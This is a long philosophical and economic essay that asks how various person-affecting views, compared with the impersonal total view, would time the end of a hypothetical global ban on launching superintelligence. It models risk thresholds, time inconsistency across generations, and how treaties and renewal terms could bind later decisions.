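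Every generation in this scenario reaches the same verdict, so the objection doesn't depend on inconsistency. A view can be consistent and still lead each generation to take a terrible risk. If that is right, making presentism consistent wouldn't be enough to make it acceptable.

A defender of presentism could correctly reply that our ancestors never had such a gamble, since no alchemist had close to a 1% chance of success, but then presentism would have been harmless only by luck. The defender could also say that extinction would not have wronged the people who were never born, which returns us to the non-identity problem.

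The more promising response is to give future people a little weight. If each generation counted the next ten, assuming they were equally large and lived 80 years each, by our arithmetic a weight of about 4% would be enough for it to refuse. How governments behave may also be evidence for some weight. The commenter said that governments plan nuclear waste storage for hundreds of years, and Bostrom answered that they spend much less on such things than on people now alive. Both claims can be true, and together they suggest a weight between 0 and 1.

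### Whether other person-affecting views do better

Presentism isn't the only person-affecting view, and some of the others give steadier verdicts on the ban. To compare them, we again assume that the same children are born up to the launch, whichever date governments have chosen, and leave out anyone born after it. We worked out the dates from the example with eighty-year lives.

| View | Best launch date, judged in year 0 | Judged in year 40 | A known cost |
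|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | Year 25 | About year 41 | Ignores everyone not yet born |
| Necessitarianism | Year 25 | About year 41 | An option that nobody takes can decide who counts |
| Strict comparativism | Year 42 | Year 42 | Can rank outcomes in a circle |
| Actualism | Year 42, if that is when governments will launch | Year 42, on the same condition | Can leave the people who count worse off |

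If governments could launch a superintelligence in year 0, only the people alive then will exist whatever happens. Necessitarians therefore agree with presentists at both dates, and their verdict moves just as far. But if nobody could build a superintelligence before year 25, everyone born by then counts from the start, and the best launch date for all of them is about year 36. The verdict still moves after that, by about six years instead of about 17.

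Strict comparativists compare launch dates in pairs. Their choice between year 0 and year 25 depends only on the people alive in year 0, who prefer year 25. Their choice between year 25 and year 42 also depends on everyone born in the first 25 years, and year 42 is better for that larger group. In our example, year 42 beats every other date, and it still does in year 40. So a strict comparativist would choose year 42 from the start, while presentists reach it only after several postponements.

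This steadiness fails if different end dates lead to different children. Comparativists and necessitarians in year 0 would then count only the people alive at the time, and both would return to year 25.

The comparativist ranking isn't circular in our example, though we saw earlier that it can be. Arrhenius has another objection that would remain even if we accepted circular rankings. In his Energy Policy Case, a country can adopt a policy that would make its present people slightly better off, but its waste would make later people miserable. Those later people would exist only because of the policy. Without it, different people would live in their place and have very good lives. Strict comparativists ignore both groups of future people, so they favour the policy, as do presentists and necessitarians.

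A view that counts misery but ignores happiness gets this case right. But if the later people have lives that are just barely worth living, the view again favors the slight gain to present people. Arrhenius also doubts that the asymmetry makes sense. The usual argument is that existing can't be better for someone than never existing, because there would have been nobody for non-existence to be worse for. But if so, existing can't be worse for someone either.

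One could also count everybody but give extra weight to people who exist under both options. Arrhenius calls this soft comparativism and finds that it can still lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. It can also favour an outcome where everyone has less welfare, if the better outcome leaves particular people worse off than they might have been under some third option.

### Actualism and the cost to actual people

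Suppose governments will in fact launch in year 25. Everyone born by then is actual, and waiting until year 36 would be better for them, so an actualist thinks the plan is a mistake. If governments will in fact launch in year 42, no other date is better for the people born by then, so an actualist approves of that plan in year 0 and still approves in year 40.

Later dates can pass the same test. If a launch will happen in year 60, moving it to year 42 would prevent the births of people who will actually live. If an actualist counts this as losing all the good in their lives, year 60 looks right as well. So under actualism, each of several incompatible plans may be right if governments are going to carry it out. Philosophers call this kind of dependence normative variance.

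Gustafsson (2024), in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, describes a different problem, with choices made in sequence. You first decide whether Bob will exist. If he won't, Alice's welfare is 3. If he will, you then choose whether to give Alice 2 and Bob 5, or Alice 4 and Bob 1.

At that later point both Alice and Bob are actual, so you would choose the larger total and leave Alice with 2. Suppose you foresee this and decide not to create Bob. Alice is then the only actual person, and your decision seems right, since 3 is better for her than 2. But you could have created Bob and then given Alice 4. Alice, the only person who counts, ends up worse off than she could have been, although you followed the view at each step.

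Gustafsson shows that, in the same example, it doesn't help to plan for the best sequence of choices available to you, whether or not you would carry it out. On this approach, you should create Bob for the sake of giving Alice 4, and then, once he exists, you should give her 2.

The example works equally well against presentism if Bob has been born by the time of the later choice. Alice then corresponds to the people of year 0, and Bob to the people born during the ban. In our main example, the people of year 0 avoid Alice's trap because even a launch postponed to year 42 is better for them than launching at once. With other numbers, they might launch immediately because they don't trust their successors to keep to the plan.

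### Deriving the asymmetry from consistency

Some philosophers use consistency over time to support person-affecting ethics. They discuss the procreation asymmetry, the common belief that we have a reason not to create a miserable person but no reason to create a happy one for that person's own sake. A view that ignores merely possible people can explain why we needn't create the happy person, but it doesn't easily explain what is wrong with creating the miserable one.

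Bader, in *The asymmetry*, explains one half with a person-affecting view and the other with a structural requirement of consistency. Nakamura (2026), in a conference talk, derives both from an axiom of dynamic consistency. The idea is that if you create a miserable person, that person then exists and counts, so you must condemn what you did, whereas if you don't create a happy person, no one comes to exist whose interests would make you revise your judgement. Nakamura argues that the same mechanism explains common judgements about the non-identity problem, such as that it's wrong to have a child with a worse life when you could have had a different child with a better one.

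We can apply a similar test to the ban by requiring people to choose a date they won't have to condemn once they count the children born in the meantime. Year 25 fails, because by then the population includes many young people who would gain from waiting. Year 60 fails too, because the people of year 42 would already want to launch. Only year 42 passes, which gives presentists a principled reason to adopt it in year 0, if they accept that people who don't count yet can limit which choices are permissible now.

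Anyone who takes this route faces a difficult question about how much consistency to require. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist demographic norms*, requires it in every possible sequence of decisions, including those that affect who will exist. He also assumes a form of ethical liberalism, a weak continuity condition, and the ethical irrelevance of distant ancestors. Together these assumptions imply classical utilitarianism, which counts everyone who might ever live. A person-affecting theorist who wants to use consistency to explain the asymmetry therefore has to require less of it than Hammond does, or reject one of his other assumptions.

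## What a generation can do when it foresees the next verdict

In our example, the people of year 0 want a launch in year 25, but they can foresee that the people of year 25 will postpone it. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), the economist Robert Strotz studied what a rational person should do in this position. He imagined someone deciding how to spread a fixed stock of goods over the rest of their life. Unless this person discounts the future at a constant rate, they will generally make a plan and later want to drop it, even if everything goes as expected.

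People who don't notice the problem keep replanning, and Strotz called them spendthrifts. People who do notice can bind themselves, like Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up before they sailed past the Sirens. Strotz bound himself by taking his nine-month academic salary in twelve instalments, although this cost him interest. Or they can choose the best plan that they will actually carry out, which Strotz called consistent planning.

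Near the end of the paper, he applies the same ideas to a family of brothers. The oldest decides how to share out the income from an estate. Each year the oldest dies and the next brother, who has different favourites, takes over. The brother in charge can set up an irrevocable trust or give his own favourites extra while he still has the power. This case is closer to the ban because the people who abandon the plan aren't the people who made it.

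To plan consistently, the people of year 0 have to reason backwards. From year 42 on, whoever is alive will want to launch immediately. Before then, every population would rather wait until year 42 than launch. So the people of year 0 can only launch at once or start a ban that will end in year 42.

| What the people of year 0 do | Actual launch | Expected further years of life for them |
|---|---|---|
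| Launch at once | Year 0 | 280 |
| Plan for year 25 and don't foresee the delay | Year 42 | 346 |
| Foresee the delay and start the ban anyway | Year 42 | 346 |
| Bind their successors to year 25 | Year 25 | 385 |

A generation that foresees the delay should still start the ban, because its members can expect 346 years with the ban and only 280 without it. They each lose 39 expected years because they can't prevent the delay.

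### A vote in year 0, and the chance that the ban never ends

A presentist adds up everyone's prospects, but a real ban would probably need majority support. Suppose people vote purely in their own interest. If they believe the ban will end in year 25, everyone under 55 gains from it, or 69% of the population. If they foresee that it will last until year 42, only people under about 38 gain, or 47%. Among people aged 18 and over, support falls from 60% to 32%. So voters who foresee the longer ban could reject it even though it still gives people more years on average.

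On this model, younger adults should support a long ban and older adults should oppose it, with a sharp break at the age where people no longer expect to live until the launch. Polling support for a ban by age would be a weak test of this. For example, a retired woman may support a ban because she thinks superintelligence would kill her grandchildren, and may never have considered that it could give her another thousand years. Bostrom adds that some people want the technology sooner for profit or glory, that people can misjudge their own interests, and that they may give whatever answer sounds respectable. A better survey would ask everyone to assume the same risk and benefits, then ask when they would launch.

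The people of year 0 also have to consider that the ban might never end, which would leave them with only 40 more years on average. If they could hold their successors to year 25, they could accept up to a 30% chance of permanence before launching at once became the better choice:

(385 − 280) / (385 − 40) ≈ 30%.

But if they expect a launch in year 42, the ban is worth less to them to begin with, and the limit falls to 22%:

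(346 − 280) / (346 − 40) ≈ 22%.

The opposite failure would do these people less harm. If the ban collapsed in year 10 and a launch followed at the forecast risk of 72%, they could expect 348 years of life, about the same as if the ban had lasted until year 42. A chaotic collapse might make the launch more dangerous than forecast.

### Generations that favour themselves

Economists have mostly studied the conflict between generations as a problem about saving. The standard model comes from Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*. Each generation inherits some wealth, consumes part of it and passes on the rest. It judges the outcome by

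*u*(*c*<sub>0</sub>) + *β*[*δu*(*c*<sub>1</sub>) + *δ*²*u*(*c*<sub>2</sub>) + …],

where *c*<sub>0</sub> is its own consumption, *c*<sub>1</sub> is the next generation's, and so on. The factor *δ* makes each generation count somewhat less than the one before it. If *β* is 1, a generation weighs itself against its children exactly as it weighs its children against its grandchildren. Fels and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Perfect and total altruism across the generations*, give the same kind of formula and quote Phelps and Pollak's name for this case, "perfect altruism". When *β* is below 1, each generation gives itself extra weight.

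No generation can control what later ones save. In equilibrium, each saves the amount that is best by its own standard, given what it correctly expects the others to do.

To see what goes wrong, let *β* be 0.5 and *δ* be 0.8, and let *u* be the logarithm of consumption. By our arithmetic, each generation passes on

*βδ* / (1 − *δ* + *βδ*) = 67%

of its wealth, but wants all later generations to pass on 80%. If every generation passed on 77%, all of them would be better off by their own standards. They can't get there, because each would do better still by passing on less while the others kept to 77%.

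In our example, superintelligence arrives too late for the people who started the ban. If keeping a ban were like saving in Phelps and Pollak's model, each generation would want the next one to do the waiting, and superintelligence would arrive too early. The results differ because generations in their model don't overlap.

Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2017), in *Future-biased intergenerational altruism*, study generations that foresee the next one's verdict. In their simplest case, people live for two periods and care only about themselves, and each government maximises a weighted sum of the welfare of the young and old people then alive. Today's government doesn't care about anyone born later, so it would like the next government to consume everything immediately. But the next government does care about the newly born, so it postpones some of the consumption. We found the same pattern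 under the ban, with the launch in place of consumption.

A government in their model can't directly control how much its successors will give the old. It can still influence them by changing what they inherit, in this case by investing more so that there will be more to share.

The people of year 0 could do something similar by paying for safety research. Suppose this made the risk fall by 2% a year instead of 1%. Later populations would then launch around year 39, only three years earlier than before, but at a risk of 36% instead of 52%. The people of year 0 could expect 483 years of life instead of 346. They would still prefer a launch in year 27, but this disagreement with later populations would matter much less to them than the extra safety.

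### Weighing people from their birthdates

Another way to avoid the reversal is to change how much each person counts. In *Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Finite Lifetimes* (1988), Calvo and Obstfeld asked when a government planner who cares about both living and future people would stick to a plan. Their earlier working paper, *Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Uncertain Lifetimes* (1985), gives the argument at length.

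Calvo and Obstfeld show that a planner who measures the welfare of the living from today and the welfare of the unborn from birth will generally be inconsistent over time. Once new people are born, the planner starts measuring their welfare from the current date instead of from their birth, and so wants to change what the plan gives them. An earlier model by Paul Samuelson has a cruder version of the problem. In each period, its planner would want to give the old nothing, although the previous period's plan had provided for them.

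Calvo and Obstfeld's solution is to measure everyone's welfare from birth, including people who are already old. The planner may give less weight to people born later, but a person's weight relative to anyone else's must never change. They show that without this symmetry between the living and the unborn, the planner would be tempted to revise the plan. They admit that it may seem unnatural to discount living people's welfare back to their birthdates when the planner can only affect their future.

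Presentism breaks Calvo and Obstfeld's rule in the most extreme way, because a person's weight jumps from zero to one at birth. We can apply the rule to our example by making each person count slightly less than someone born a year earlier. As before, we leave out anyone born after the launch.

| How much less each later year of birth counts | Best launch date, whenever people judge it | Weight of an 80-year-old compared with a newborn |
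|---|---|---|
| 0% | Year 42 | Equal |
| 1% | Year 26 | 2.2 times |
| 2% | Year 14 | 5 times |

So there is a consistent principle that leads to almost the same date as presentists choose in year 0. But it gives an 80-year-old more than twice the weight of a newborn, and presentists think everyone alive counts equally. To be consistent and keep that equality, they have to give people who will be born during the ban the same weight as themselves, which moves the date to year 42.

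The planner in Calvo and Obstfeld's model takes births as given, but a launch date affects who is born and whether anyone is born at all. A presentist can use their result to decide how to weigh people who will exist whichever of two launch dates is chosen, but not what to do about people who would exist under only one of them.

Calvo and Obstfeld also found a source of inconsistency unrelated to weights. A government may be unable to stick to a good plan because its tools are too limited, for instance if it has to charge everyone alive the same tax whatever their age. A launch date is limited in the same way, because it can't be year 25 for the old and year 42 for the young.

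### Binding the next generation

The people of year 0 would gain most by binding their successors to launch in year 25, but it isn't obvious how they could. An expiry date on the ban only makes a launch legal. If the people of year 25 would rather wait, they can pass a new ban.

A long renewal term can make an early launch more likely, because people can no longer postpone by just a little. Suppose the ban expires in year 25 and the treaty allows renewal for three years at a time. The people of year 25 will renew it, and their successors will do the same until about year 42. Now suppose that each renewal must last at least 22 years and that nobody can end a term early. The people of year 25 can expect 529 years each if they let the ban lapse and launch, and slightly less if they renew it until year 47, so they launch.

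Gonzalez and colleagues describe a law that sustains itself in a similar way. In their account, a government may set up a pension scheme in which the young pay for the old. Later governments keep it, even though it slows growth and harms later generations, because each faces the same choice as the government that introduced it.

Fear that the ban would become permanent could also make people keep to the launch date. If the people of year 25 thought postponing had even a 2% chance of making the ban permanent, they would do better to launch on time. They would each gain about 10 expected years by postponing, but lose about 500 if the ban became permanent.

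These arrangements all depend on the forecast being right. Strotz thought uncertainty was the main reason people don't bind themselves more often, since they will give something up to keep their options open. If the discovery we imagined earlier halved the risk in year 20, the surviving members of the first population would lose about 50 expected years each under a treaty that locked the ban in place until year 25. Locking in a launch date would be worse, because researchers might find in year 24 that the danger was much greater than expected.

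People who fear endless postponement can be certain of preventing it by launching before anyone can object. In the earlier case where the risk stays at 97% and every population postpones the launch, the people of year 0 get 40 more years each under the ban and 42 on average from an immediate launch. So presentists who foresee the endless delay, and have no other way to prevent it, should accept a 97% risk of extinction for an average gain of two years. We think this is a better argument against presentism than for the launch.

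### Jefferson's nineteen years

Even if the people of year 0 could bind later generations, they might have no right to. Thomas Jefferson made the classic case against such a right in a letter to James Madison in September 1789. He wrote that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but can't dispose of it after death. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that every law and constitution should expire after that long.

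Jefferson expected people to reply that a later generation could always repeal a law it disliked, but he thought this inadequate because factions, bribery and private interests make repeal difficult even when most people want it. His objection applies to a permanent ban, which continues by default even if most people living under it would rather end it.

In our example, where people live longer than they did in 1789, half of adults aged 21 and over die within about 30 years. A ban under Jefferson's rule would therefore expire in year 30. The people alive then would want to renew it, but only for about another twelve years.

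Madison replied the following February, arguing that some debts pay for things that benefit later generations, such as the American Revolution, so it is fair for those generations to share the cost. He also worried that if all laws expired together, nobody could rely on property or contracts. He thought people could consent to an old law by leaving it in place.

The point about shared benefits fits the ban fairly well. Someone born in year 20 inherits the restrictions, but also a risk that has fallen from 80% to 65% while other people waited and died. Tacit consent is harder to accept here, because if a country must give up its large chip clusters to leave the treaty, staying in doesn't show that its people agree with the ban.

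Jefferson's principle also counts against launching early. Nobody can undo a launch, while later generations can repeal a ban, though perhaps with great difficulty. If the launch fails, there will be no next generation to have rights. Someone who wants to leave choices open should therefore be more reluctant to launch than to extend a ban, even though extending it means that many people now alive will die before they get to choose.

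Strotz raises a version of the same question about a single person who sets up an irrevocable trust and later tries to revoke it. Should we respect the wishes of the earlier self or the later self? He found this hard to answer because a person over time is like a series of different individuals. Odysseus had himself tied up and could expect to be grateful afterwards, but the people of year 0 would be binding other people.

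### How a pause hardens

Whether the people of year 0 should start a ban depends a good deal on how likely it is to become permanent. Bostrom lists permanence among the many ways a pause could go wrong.

Some other items on his list would make it harder for a later generation to end the ban. If chips and algorithms keep improving while the ban holds, lifting it could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities, which would be more dangerous than steady progress. The people of year 42 might then face a risk well above 52% and decide to wait, and the longer they waited, the bigger the jump would be. Governments might also build a powerful apparatus to enforce the ban, which could push society towards totalitarianism. A recession caused by the ban could leave people more pessimistic about the future and more inclined to fight over what they have.

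He also worries about pauses that fail sooner. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to accept one later, when it would do more good. Work may move to less scrupulous countries or, if the rules exempt national security, to the military. Countries may cheat, or go to war because they suspect others of cheating.

How likely a pause is to become permanent depends on who imposes it. When a leading company slows down by itself, the pause ends once a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last much longer. Bostrom thinks it is more likely to last too long if it comes from a mass movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. He thinks a tightly enforced global ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent.

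Both outcomes have happened before. In 1974 biologists called for a moratorium on some kinds of genetic engineering, and within about two years they were working under new safety guidelines instead. In 2011 Germany suspended several nuclear reactors for three months after the Fukushima accident. Most of them never restarted, and the country closed its last reactors in 2023. We can't tell from either case whether the chance for a superintelligence ban is above or below 22%.

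Suppose the ban has a 1% chance each year of becoming permanent. We calculate that the people alive in year 0 would want to launch in year 15, and that later populations would postpone the launch only to about year 19. This risk shrinks the disagreement from 17 years to four because it gives even the young a strong reason to hurry. This assumes that they recognise the danger, and people who have grown up under a ban may not.

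### The case for leaving the end open

Supporters of an indefinite pause can argue that the decision to end it should depend on the risk rather than on a date fixed in advance. Carlsmith describes people who want to stop all dangerous development first and work out how to restart it once the situation is stable. Some of them don't expect current methods ever to produce a safe superintelligence, so they would use the time to enhance human intelligence instead. Bostrom writes that Yudkowsky and Soares also seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, with the help of genetically engineered geniuses. That plan would require waiting at least until those geniuses had grown up.

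Carlsmith doubts that a ban could last for decades. Too many countries could build dangerous systems, new leaders might pull out, and research on algorithms is hard to stop. He would prefer a system that decides at each stage whether AI developers may go on to the next. If he is right that bans are so fragile, the people of year 0 should worry less that the ban will be permanent and more that it will collapse in a disorderly way.

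Ordinary politics may also matter more than births and deaths. Dong-Xuan and Bich (2024), in *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting*, mention changes of the party in power as one reason governments abandon earlier plans. The government could easily change ten times before year 42 of a ban.

Carlsmith also warns against very high standards for lifting a ban, such as a formal proof of safety or an overwhelming consensus, because people remain exposed to other dangers while they wait. The Future of Life Institute's Statement may have this problem, since it requires a broad scientific consensus on safety. In our example, the risk in year 42 is still 52%, which no scientist would call safe. If "safe" means a risk of 1%, the condition wouldn't be met for more than 400 years, so the ban would outlast everyone alive in year 0. But if the risk fell by 10% a year, it would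 reach 1% in year 42.

The Statement's other condition, strong public support, protects people from a launch they don't want, but it also allows the postponements that the people of year 0 would like to prevent.

The Yudkowsky–Soares treaty is the hardest of the proposals to escape. Amendments need unanimity, so a single government that preferred to wait could block a change that all the others wanted. The Sanders–Casar bill would be easier to undo, since a later Congress could repeal it like any other law. But its temporary pause could become permanent, because the new agency might never finish the rules that would end it.

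## Whether the sequence of verdicts approaches the impersonal one

Each time the presentists in our example revise the launch date, they count more of the people born under the ban, and the date moves later. The total view, which gives the impersonal answer, also recommends a long wait, but it counts those people from the start, along with everyone who might live after a launch. The presentists' date moves towards the total view's but stops about 175 years short of it.

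### Safety before speed

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts with a calculation that seems to favour hurrying. A very advanced civilisation could spread to other stars, and the group of galaxies around ours contains about ten trillion of them. If ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay would mean losing more than ten trillion possible lives. The figure is far higher if computers could run conscious minds. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible would apparently have to prioritise faster technology over almost everything else.

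He concludes that they should put safety first. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could cause would last years or decades, so a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the possible future, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Existential risk covers extinction and anything else that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, and he calculates that cutting it by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The argument also works on weaker versions of the total view, in which later lives count somewhat less or each additional life adds less value than the one before, as long as some large part of the value keeps adding up.

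He reached a different conclusion for person-affecting views. Under these views, safety can't simply come first, because existing people would need the technology to arrive within their lifetimes to benefit from it. He quantified this trade-off in 2026.

The 10-million-year figure assumes that waiting is safe. Under a real ban, a war or an engineered disease could still wipe out humanity before anyone launched a superintelligence. Binder's model includes this risk. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk of extinction.

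In our notation, let *b* be the yearly chance that something other than a launch wipes out humanity. The chance that humanity survives until year *T* and then launches successfully is

*S*(*T*) = e<sup>−*bT*</sup> × (1 − *p*(*T*)).

Another year's wait costs *b*(1 − *p*), because humanity may not survive to make a launch that would have worked. It gains *rp*, because the launch becomes safer. These are equal when

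*p*\* = *b*/(*b* + *r*).

Even a small background risk greatly shortens the wait. If *b* is 0.1% a year and a launch has a 90% chance of success, then by our arithmetic one more percentage point of safety justifies a delay of up to about 11 years.

### How much a pause achieves

The rule also depends on *r*, the speed of safety progress, which is the focus of recent work on pauses. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models an AI company that divides its computing power among serving customers, building stronger models and doing safety research. In its main scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The company could instead put all its computing power into safety research for a while and then follow its original development path up to a year late. That would reduce the chance to 8%, even if safety research were only just productive enough for the company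 to meet the limits on both risk and delay.

These figures come from one forecasting group's judgements, and safety research reduces the danger much faster in the scenario than in our example. It halves the danger in 2.9 months when all the company's computing power is devoted to it, compared with 69 years in our example, where the risk falls by 1% a year.

If the launch risk in our example halved every 2.9 months, presentists would launch after about 1.8 years and someone following the impersonal rule after about 2.7, so the choice of view would make little practical difference. If the risk fell by 10% a year instead, they would launch in about years 20 and 42, respectively. The choice of view decides whether several generations live and die under the ban only when safety research is slow.

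### Year 42 and year 217

In the earlier example, people live eighty years and the launch risk falls by 1% a year. Suppose the impersonal aim is to make a successful launch as likely as possible, and the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year. The threshold is then about 9%, and the launch risk takes 217 years to fall that far.

| Launch date | Who would choose it | Risk at launch | Chance that humanity survives to launch successfully |
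|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | Nobody | 80% | 20% |
| Year 25 | Presentists in year 0 | 62% | 37% |
| Year 42 | Presentists who keep revising the date | 52% | 46% |
| Year 217 | Someone following the impersonal rule | 9% | 73% |

The background risk gives presentists a small reason to hurry too. Including it in their calculation moves their final date from year 42 to year 39.

The difference comes from whose survival matters. Each year, one in 80 of the people presentists count dies, and a later launch can't extend those lives. On the impersonal view, births make up for deaths, and the irreplaceable loss is human extinction, which has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. On both views, the yearly risk of loss counts against the yearly gain in safety, but the risk is more than twelve times as high for presentists.

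This also explains why revising the date doesn't close the gap. Counting newcomers keeps the death rate at 1 in 80 but can't lower it, because the newcomers die too.

The impersonal plan is very bad for the people who live under it. If governments launched in year 42, the people alive then could each expect about 666 more years. If governments waited until year 217, those people would live an average of 40 more years, and all of them would be dead by year 122. More than two whole populations would live and die between the two dates. Humanity would also have about a one-in-five chance of dying out before it launched. On the impersonal view, these losses are justified because the chance of a successful launch rises from 46% to 73%.

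Presentists sometimes wait longer than someone following the impersonal rule would. In the earlier case where the launch risk stays at 97% forever, each new population of presentists postpones the launch again. Someone following the impersonal rule might also wait if they thought safety research could start making progress again. If they were sure it couldn't, they would launch immediately for a 3% chance of a vast future, because waiting wouldn't make the launch safer and humanity might die out in the meantime.

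### Adding up everyone who lived under the ban

By year 217, presentists at one date or another have counted everyone who lived under the ban. Perhaps their separate verdicts add up to the impersonal one.

To test this, we can add up the expected years of life of everyone who lives before the launch, whenever they were born. A newborn replaces each person who dies during the ban, so a delay no longer reduces the number of people counted who can benefit from a launch. With no background risk, every extra year of the ban would increase the total, so nobody would ever launch. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the best date is year 341, when the launch risk is 2.6%.

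So the combined verdict overshoots the impersonal one by more than a century. It counts the additional people who live because the ban lasts longer, but not those who would live because a launch succeeded.

Counting that second group brings the date back. Let *M* be the number of years of life a successful launch would bring for each person alive at the time, including the lives of people born afterwards. The threshold is then

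(*b* − 1/*M*)/(*b* + *r*).

When *M* is 1,400, nobody born after the launch counts, and the best date is year 341. The date falls to year 227 when *M* is 10,000 and approaches year 217 as *M* grows further. A population of today's size that lasted another 10,000 years would be enough to bring the date within about ten years of the impersonal one, so getting that close doesn't require Bostrom's trillions of lives.

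Some people will be born only if a superintelligence launch succeeds, and presentists can never count them in time to affect the decision to launch. They don't exist before the launch, and once they are born, later presentists count them in full, but the decision has already been made. Children born under a ban, by contrast, start to count while governments can still change the launch date.

### If people lived for centuries under the ban

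The gap exists because people die much more often than civilisations do, so it should shrink if ordinary medicine greatly extended life during the ban. Bostrom tests how this would affect the best pause in several scenarios. In the one below, developers already have a system ready to launch, and safety research progresses quickly at first, then slows.

| Yearly death rate before launch | Discount rate | Best wait at 20% initial risk | At 80% | At 99% |
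|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 3% | 6.6 months | 2.6 years | 5.6 years |
| 1 in 40 | 3% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 1 in 1,400 | 3% | 1.3 years | 18.0 years | 26.4 years |
| 1 in 1,400 | 1.5% | 5.1 years | 33.8 years | 43.0 years |

The longest waits become several times longer but remain within an ordinary lifetime. Bostrom attributes this partly to the early burst of safety progress and partly to discounting. Someone who counts each later year 3% less than the one before is about as impatient for a launch as someone who faces an extra 3% chance of dying each year, and a drug that stopped ageing wouldn't change that impatience.

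Our example has no discounting, so longer lives make much more difference to it. Here the death rate covers every cause, including extinction.

| Life expectancy under the ban | Presentist risk threshold | Launch date |
|---|---|---|
| 80 years | 52% | Year 42 |
| 200 years | 28% | Year 103 |
| 560 years | 9% | Year 217 |
| 1,000 years | 2.6% | Year 341 |

At a life expectancy of about 560 years, presentists would by coincidence choose the same date as someone following the impersonal rule. If life expectancy were higher, presentists would be the more cautious of the two.

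With a background risk of 0.1% a year, people under the ban can expect to live at most 1,000 years, even if only extinction can kill them. Their annual risk of death would then equal civilisation's risk of extinction, yet their threshold is 2.6%, compared with 9% on the impersonal view. A successful launch would raise their life expectancy only from 1,000 years to 1,400, so they have little reason to take the risk. On the impersonal view, a successful launch is worth vastly more.

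The two views would therefore agree reliably only if people lived almost as long as civilisation does and each gained enormously from a launch. Gustafsson and Kosonen, in *Prudential Longtermism*, consider whether the second condition might already hold for some people alive today. Prudential longtermism is true of a person if what we do now affects that person's expected well-being mainly through its effects in the far future, which they take to begin in 100 years.

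Gustafsson and Kosonen first consider treatments that stop ageing. If people kept the 0.13% yearly death rate of Americans aged about 30, they would live for 770 years on average, and 27% of them would live for at least 1,000. They calculate that someone who otherwise has 50 years left can expect more years of life after the next century than during it if the treatment has more than about an 8% chance of working for that person.

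The stronger version of Gustafsson and Kosonen's thesis requires 10,000 times as many expected years in the far future as in the next century. Stopping ageing provides less than eight times as many, because people would still die in accidents. So they turn to uploading, which means scanning a brain and running it on a computer. An uploaded person could have many copies, each living for a very long time. Whether that would benefit the original person depends on several disputed claims: that the copies would be conscious, that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, and that having more copies is better for a person. Gustafsson and Kosonen accept that uploading may be unlikely to work, but think even a small chance of so much life could outweigh everything else.

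If they are right, the far future can matter as much on a person-affecting view as on the total view. The best launch date would still differ between the two. Gustafsson and Kosonen point out that someone with a person-affecting view should accept more existential risk from AI than other longtermists do, because fast progress improves that person's own chance of living to see life extension.

The same thing happens in our example if people still die at 80 under the ban but a successful launch would give each survivor a practically unlimited lifespan. The presentist threshold rises from 52% to 55%, and the final date moves from year 42 to about year 37. A larger benefit from a successful launch moves the presentists' final date further from the impersonal one, unless they can also expect to be alive in year 217.

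One critic of prudential longtermism replies that it changes nothing about what to do now, because almost any plan for one's own life 900 years from now can safely wait. The critic makes an exception for death and other irreversible losses. That exception covers a launch that might kill everyone.

### Caring about descendants

People who won't live to see a launch may still care how it turns out. If a woman cares about everything that matters to her son, and he will care about his own children, then she has a stake in her grandchildren's lives. Concern can extend far beyond one lifetime through such links, much as it does in Phelps and Pollak's model of saving.

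But the concern weakens with each generation. If everyone cares half as much about the next generation as about themselves, grandchildren count for a quarter and great-grandchildren for an eighth. With 30 years between generations, concern falls by about 2.3% a year, faster than the death rate in our example. For it to fall by no more than 0.1% a year, the yearly risk of extinction, each generation would have to care about the next at least 97% as much as about itself.

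A wish for humanity to survive needn't fade like this, since it isn't directed at anyone in particular. Gustafsson and Kosonen mention the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argues that much of what people do now is valuable partly because later generations will carry it on. For example, a medical researcher may spend her career on a disease that nobody will cure in her lifetime, and much of the point of her work would be lost if no researchers came after her.

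To see how strong such a wish would have to be, suppose each person values a successful launch, for the sake of whoever comes later, as much as *K* more years of their own life. The presentist then adds *K* × *S*(*T*) to each person's expected years. We calculated the dates below for different values of *K*, and all of them account for the background risk of extinction.

| *K*, in years of one's own life | Best launch date, judged in year 0 | When later populations would launch |
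|---|---|---|
| 0 | Year 24 | Year 39 |
| 500 | Year 34 | Year 51 |
| 2,000 | Year 217 | Year 79 |
| 10,000 | Year 217 | Year 141 |
| 100,000 | Year 217 | Year 203 |

As *K* increases, the date judged best in year 0 moves gradually into the forties. When *K* reaches about 1,070 years, the date jumps to year 217. Nobody alive in year 0 will live past year 80, so if they give up their own chance of a longer life, they may as well choose the date that is best for humanity.

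When *K* is 2,000, the people alive in year 0 want to wait until year 217, but the people alive in year 79 want to launch at once. Both groups have the same wish for humanity to survive, but those alive in year 79 can also expect to gain about 900 years each from launching. So the verdict is still inconsistent over time, but the revisions now bring the launch forward instead of postponing it.

This is the only change we tested that brings the sequence steadily closer to the impersonal answer. But the sequence reaches that answer only as *K* grows without limit, because at every date some living people stand to gain from not waiting.

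### How much people do care

Bostrom's readers disagreed with him about how strong this concern is. One of them argued that existing people care about humanity's future, so an analysis that treats them as indifferent to it isn't really about their interests. He thought almost any politician would call universal infertility extremely catastrophic, even if everyone now alive lived happily until they died.

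Bostrom replied that, of two simple descriptions of how governments behave, "they benefit current citizens" is less inaccurate than "they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live". He suggested that governments may on balance take resources from future generations, since they borrow to pay for present consumption. The reader agreed that governments care less about future people than about present ones, but said this is very different from not caring at all whether humanity dies out.

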